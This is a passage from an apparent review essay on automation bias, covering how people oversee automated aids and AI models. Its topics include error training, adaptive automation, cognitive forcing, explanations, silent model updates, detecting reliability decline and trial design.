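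At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which about 74% of students accepted. This rate was almost the same between the groups, so seeing misses had not made students more sceptical of diagnoses. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the readings more often when the aid was silent. Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread between functions of the same component, but in these experiments it stayed with the function that had failed. Training should therefore include every kind of error that operators will face.

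Checking did not always stop students from accepting the wrong diagnosis. On earlier faults, those who rejected it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of the students who accepted it had, just beforehand, looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

In the summary of their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too strong if it means training has no effect, since Bahner and colleagues' students overlooked far fewer faults at the automation's first failure if they had seen it miss faults in training. Some evidence from AI is similar. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, but by then they had also had more practice.

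### Taking the task back for a while

Operators may also watch automation better after doing its job themselves. A follow-up to the gauge experiments tested this over three 30-minute sessions. For the first 40 minutes, everyone caught few of the automated monitor's failures. One group then watched the gauges without the monitor for ten minutes. In another group, the monitor was turned off for ten minutes only for people who had been catching too few failures. When the monitor came back on, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

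Switching a task back and forth between a person and a computer seems to do little harm to performance, at least over short periods. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people do all three cockpit tasks by hand for ten minutes, hand one task to the computer for ten minutes, and then take it back. They repeated this cycle four times. People tracked the joystick target better while the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and they did no worse at the automated task after taking it back. But only six people handed over each task, so the experiment could have missed a small loss.

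*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and the handling of failures by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). It also reduced workload by about 0.50. These averages include both systems that give people more to do and systems that give them less, so they don't measure how much people gain from taking a task back.

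The gains also depended on what triggered the switch, and were smallest and least consistent when the trigger was a change in the operator's performance. Johnson suggests that a machine that takes over after a small slip can annoy operators who could have recovered by themselves. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, people got the task back when their monitoring was poor.

A programmer could do something similar with a coding agent by occasionally writing part of the code by hand. This might also preserve skill, but only two of Johnson's studies tested how well people worked without the automation afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

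### Planted errors

Airports use a different method to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and a message then reveals that the threat was fictional. Screeners get immediate feedback and more targets to find, and their employer can measure how many they miss.

If the prevalence effect works as it did in the earlier example, planting errors in an AI's output should make reviewers catch more of the real ones. If 1% of outputs were wrong and an employer planted errors in another 9%, the reviewer would miss about four in ten real errors instead of seven in ten.

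But the reviewer would also reject about 39 good outputs in every 1,000 instead of seven, and have to deal with 90 planted errors. Planting errors makes the reviewer more willing to report errors but no better at distinguishing them from correct outputs. It is worthwhile only if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

The planted errors also need to be of the same kinds as the real ones, because practice with one kind of failure did not carry over to another in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. A programmer who learns to block dangerous commands may be no better at noticing that a billing program ignores refunds. Someone must also remove every planted error before the work goes into use. Anthropic avoided the risk of leaving one in when it tested permission prompts, because it changed only the text on the screen.

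### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to do this, which they called cognitive forcing. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes effort as the drawback of cognitive forcing. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people less inclined to think hard are more likely to rely on AI too much.

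Deciding before seeing a model's advice can improve accuracy because people can then recheck the answers where they and the model disagree. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82 questions in 100, and both be wrong on only one of those. On the other 18, one of them must be wrong. Rechecking those 18 would cover nine of the model's ten errors. Someone who sees the advice first may never notice that they would have disagreed.

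The drawback is that the person has to do every case unaided, which loses most of the time the AI could have saved. A second look also helps only if it can show whether the person or the AI was right. Otherwise, people may stick with their first answer.

Simply withholding an answer is less promising. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), removing a language model's direct answers reduced overreliance, but people often took longer and appropriate reliance did not reliably improve. Users may also reject such steps, just as many Claude Code users turned off its permission prompts.

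### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations don't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), they made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. People did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence. *PaperTrail* cites a similar result for language models, whose explanations tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

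Explanations can also make no difference. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were about equally confident in their decisions whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none (5.70 to 5.78 out of 7). The AI's stated certainty had a clearer effect, with people slightly more confident when it was high (about 5.9) than when it was low (about 5.6).

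Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, tested whether a language model, GPT-4, could help people judge other programs' predictions. One program predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 76% of the time. Another predicted whether a defendant would reoffend and was right 62% of the time. GPT-4 explained how each fact about the person, such as their education, might have led to the prediction. People who saw these explanations, one by one or all together, were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction.

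This is partly because Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to justify whatever the program had predicted, so it produced arguments for wrong predictions as well as right ones. They then trained an algorithm on how earlier participants had reacted to each reason, and used it to choose which reasons to show. This significantly improved accuracy and reduced overreliance, even though people saw fewer reasons. Choosing reasons better can therefore make an explanation useful, but designers need data on how people respond to it.

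Explanations are more likely to help when they make an answer easier to check, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that their value depends on the effort involved. For example, if a program draws a route through a maze, anyone can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall, while finding a route from scratch could take minutes. People couldn't use the reasons in Li and colleagues' experiment to check a prediction this way, because a low level of education could appear beside a right prediction or a wrong one.

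As automation becomes more reliable, checks must take less effort to remain worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, checking was worthwhile only if the automation failed in more than 2% of cases. If an explanation cut the effort of a check to a fifth, checking would be worthwhile at any failure rate above 0.4%.

In the research that *PaperTrail* cites, giving sources for a chatbot's factual claims reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones, which hedging and most explanations failed to do. But a source helps people judge an answer only if they read it, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people often leave links unopened. When people don't read the source, citations can do harm, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that they can increase trust even when the source gives the claim little support. One experiment placed the evidence inside the answer,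 under a button that opened the relevant text, and people engaged with it more than they do with links to another page.

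## Where findings on older automation do and do not carry over to machine learning

In the classic experiments, the experimenter set the aid's failure rate, the aid could only sound an alarm or name an option, and operators usually found out soon afterwards whether it was right. Machine-learning systems in everyday use often meet none of these conditions. Whether an older finding still applies depends on which of these conditions it requires.

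### Updates that move the errors

People who learn where an aid fails can check those cases and accept its output in the rest. An update can make that knowledge wrong even if it makes the aid more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to follow its predictions for them.

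Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers, who sorted objects as defective or sound with an AI's help. Accepting the AI's answer earned four cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead use a perfect tool, which earned them nothing. At first the AI was right on 80% of objects and always failed on one kind, such as blue squares. Workers could learn when it failed because they saw the result of every decision. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85% for some workers. They did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than workers whose AI stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

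The people who understand an aid best may lose the most when it changes. Under these payments, a worker who knew the first rule perfectly would accept 80 answers in 100, all of them right, and earn $3.20. Suppose the update corrects all 20 old errors and introduces 15 new ones. A worker who kept to the old rule would then accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earn $0.20. A worker who had learned nothing and always accepted the AI's answer would earn $1.00, up from nothing.

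Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 65/80, or 81%. When they retrained simple models that predicted reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. These were large updates, from 200 training examples to 5,000. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy.

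Accuracy can also stay the same while the errors shift to different tasks. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini to judge how much thinking 12 school mathematics tasks demanded, and asked again seven weeks later, after Google had released a new version. Gemini was right on seven tasks each time, but three of its correct answers had become wrong and three wrong ones had become right. It therefore kept four of its seven original correct answers, a compatibility of 57%. A second tool, made for teachers, fell from nine correct answers to six. With only 12 tasks, chance could explain both results, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this variation as the main difficulty in telling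 whether a model has changed.

Users may not know that an update has happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI providers disclose. All nine give their models version labels, but developers can often request a model by a general name that points to whichever version is current. One such name, deepseek-chat, stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses exactly which version is answering. A provider can also change a system's behaviour without changing the model, for example by rewriting the system's standing instructions.

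Model updates weaken two remedies that worked with older automation: showing people an aid's errors in training and telling them its accuracy. Both prepare people for the version in use at the time. If an update changes which cases the aid gets wrong, people may check the wrong cases with more confidence than if they had learned nothing about its errors.

### Noticing a silent decline

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far an aid's reliability must fall before people notice. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, they first worked with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable, usually for 60 trials. For the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was five or ten percentage points lower. Participants checked each of its answers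 and pressed a button once they believed the aid had become worse. The table shows the probability that a typical participant had pressed the button, estimated from the published statistical model.

| Fall in reliability | 75% aid, after 20 trials | 75% aid, after 100 trials | 90% aid, after 20 trials | 90% aid, after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 31% | 1% | 9% |
| 5 points | 5% | 68% | 3% | 55% |
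| 10 points | 14% | 91% | 14% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that by the end, people reported a problem with the 90% aid only after a larger fall. They suggest that a good start leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance. But people also raised far fewer false alarms about the better aid. In signal detection terms, they required more evidence before reporting a decline but were better at telling whether one had occurred.

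Tan and colleagues' participants did about as well as they would have by counting errors. If a 90% reliable aid's errors occur at random, someone who reports a decline at the fifteenth error in 100 trials will detect a five-point drop in reliability 54% of the time and a ten-point drop 92% of the time, and will report a decline 7% of the time when there is none. These figures almost match the last column. Holland and Neyedli's participants, by contrast, did not adjust their trust to much larger changes. The most likely reason for the difference is that Tan and colleagues told people to look for a decline and gave them a button for reporting it.

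Few AI users have such instructions, and a rise in the error rate is harder to notice when the system is more reliable. Suppose an observer knows a system's original error rate and wants an 80% chance of noticing that it has doubled, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If reliability falls from 90% to 80%, the observer must check about 80 outputs. If it falls from 99% to 98%, the observer must check about 900.

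Providers have struggled with the same problem. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and the company began investigating only when they became more frequent and persistent. The software developer Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, although a 56.5-hour decline that August was real.

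Claude Code had a similar problem in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes it to three unrelated product changes that affected different users at different times. One change was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after an idle hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic's reviews missed this bug, and that only later, broader tests detected a 3% drop in quality from another change.

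Some users assumed that the decline was their own fault, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). Others cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes one who still distrusted the company after it had explained the faults. Unlike an operator of the pasteurization plant, a Claude Code user saw only a small part of a changing service and could not easily tell whether the model had become worse, the task was harder or the request was badly worded.

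### One average for unlike tasks

Even a system that never changes can have very different error rates on tasks that look alike. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects users, through an experiment with 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to using it. Their performance could affect their bonuses.

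About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, from proposing ideas to writing a press release, which GPT-4 had done well in pretests. The others advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Staff at the consultants' firm had designed this case to be about as hard for a consultant as the shoe tasks, but to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

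| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 improved consultants' work on the shoe but worsened their advice on the brands. The guide did not help them avoid giving the wrong advice and may have made them more likely to give it, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

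An average over the tasks a model can and cannot do would hide the harm. If a model could do 18 of a project's 19 tasks, it would be about 95% reliable, far above the supposed 70% threshold for a useful aid. It would still be likely to make the result worse on the remaining task, and no one could identify that task from the average.

The experiment included only one task that GPT-4 did badly, which the researchers had chosen for that reason, so it cannot show how often such tasks occur in real work. Newer models may also solve the brand case, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier is "not fixed". No consultant used AI on both the shoe task and the brand case, so the results do not show that success on the first led anyone to trust GPT-4 too much on the second. Most consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand case still gave the right recommendation, so they were not simply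 copying its answer.

### Errors that are hard to count and to see

Hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ require outputs that are either right or wrong, so they apply directly to a program that marks tumours or blocks dangerous commands. A language model's report is harder to score. If a report makes 40 factual claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole report has only a 67% chance of being free of errors. The model is then 99% reliable if measured by claim and 67% reliable if measured by report, and neither figure accounts for omissions. Findings that depend on a particular reliability, such as the 70% rule, therefore have no clear meaning for such a system.

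Good writing can also make wrong answers more convincing to reviewers. In the consultant experiment, graders who did not know the correct recommendation rated how coherent and persuasive each argument was. Among consultants who recommended the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and those with AI scored between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher.

Automatic measures of quality can miss errors too. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, in conversations of 100 turns. With no update to the model, its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Over the same period, a measure of its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a measure of coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. None of the early-warning methods tested was reliable.

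A chatbot's fluent wrong answer resembles a fault that older automation missed, because both leave the screen looking normal. But operators of the older systems could see the fault by checking the gauges, while a chatbot's user may have to look for evidence elsewhere.

### When nobody learns who was right

Older findings that depend on people recognising errors are less likely to carry over when users get no feedback. These include algorithm aversion, the cry-wolf effect, and the fall and recovery of trust in the pasteurization plant. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explicitly assume in their model of alert fatigue that people learn whether each recommendation was right before they make the next decision. Users who never find out have no such reason to become more sceptical, and Jones and colleagues' participants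 kept following a consistently wrong chatbot when they received no feedback.

Complacency, by contrast, persisted in the gauge experiments, where participants got no feedback on the faults they missed. A lack of feedback should therefore make aversion rarer among AI users but leave complacency at least as common as before.

### How far the experiments resemble real use

Most of the experiments, old and new, were short. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 that compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's help. An AI tool found the papers and extracted the data, which one of the researchers checked and often corrected. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed as people gained experience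 with it, or lasted after they lost access to it.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that an average combines. In a hypothetical example, people are right on 80% of cases without AI, however long they work. With AI, they are right on 88% at first and 83% after a year. If they then lose the AI, their accuracy falls to 77%.

| Effect | Comparison | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, against never having used it | +8 points |
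| Habituation | Long use, against first use | −5 points |
| Global | Long use, against never having used it | +3 points |
| Skilling | Losing it after long use, against never having used it | −3 points |

A trial with 28 decisions per person would show a benefit of close to eight points, but an employer could expect three. The colonoscopy study in Poland examined whether using AI affected doctors' skills, but did not randomly assign doctors to use it.

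Longer trials can also give misleading results. In about a fifth of those reviewed, researchers randomized case by case whether a person saw the advice. People who see it on only half their cases get less practice with it than people who always see it. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, a long trial of this kind captures only half of the eventual change in habits. They propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others no AI, and having the rest gain or lose it at different times. This would separate the four effects but require more participants.

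The error rates are also unrealistic, since several of the aids failed on a quarter of cases or more. If the prevalence effect applies to people who check machines, people supervising a system that fails once in a thousand cases will miss a larger share of its errors than these participants did. Low stakes may bias the results the other way, because a student who could lose a few coupons has less reason to check than a doctor who could harm a patient, but nobody has measured which bias is larger.

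Findings from students and online workers are a better guide to the direction of an effect in professionals than to its size, which they estimate poorly. Pilots and experienced radiologists also followed wrong advice, but in some studies experts did so less often than beginners, and nuclear crews did not show the expected drawbacks of more automation.

### How close is the parallel?

One argument that older findings carry over to machine learning is that many of them follow from people's limited time, attention and information, and these limits do not depend on how the machine works. Older automation was also messier in real use than in the laboratory. The air traffic program Conflict Probe, for example, had no single agreed reliability figure.

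When people do get prompt feedback on a language model, they respond much as plant operators did. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on quiz matches in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On some questions an agent could answer by itself, at the risk of losing points, unless its team had muted it. The agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on, and the teams captured 79% of the points that perfect muting could have gained. Judged against perfect foresight, they acted too late in 73% of cases, but a team cannot know that an agent is poor before it has made mistakes. Practice also helped. On questions where players saw the agents' suggestions before giving a final answer, the share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the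 rounds.

The classic findings may carry over only loosely to language models, because they relate behaviour to a known error rate and a language model has no single rate. How often it errs depends on what people ask and how they ask it, so two users of the same model may face different error rates. Besides watching the model and accepting or rejecting its answers, users can question an answer, supply missing facts or ask a second model, and the first model may adapt to them in turn. Wang and Baiocchi restrict their method to fixed algorithms that give one recommendation and treat every user alike, and point out that language models violate all of these assumptions. Experiments with alarms could not have shown what happens when a person raises a good objection and the machine replies with a persuasive but false argument.

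How well the older findings carry over depends on how the system is used. A programmer who approves an agent's commands, or a radiologist who works beside a detection program, does much the same job as an operator with an alarm, so the older research is a good guide to the mistakes they will make, although not to how often they will make them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or an illness may have nothing to check the answer against and no record of the chatbot's past errors. In that case, we can apply only the more general findings about effort and attention with much confidence.

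A more direct test would follow people who use a language model for their own work over several months, vary how often it errs, and record the share of its errors they catch. If complacency works as it did with the gauges, people whose model alternates between low and high error rates should catch more errors than people whose model makes the same total number at a constant rate.
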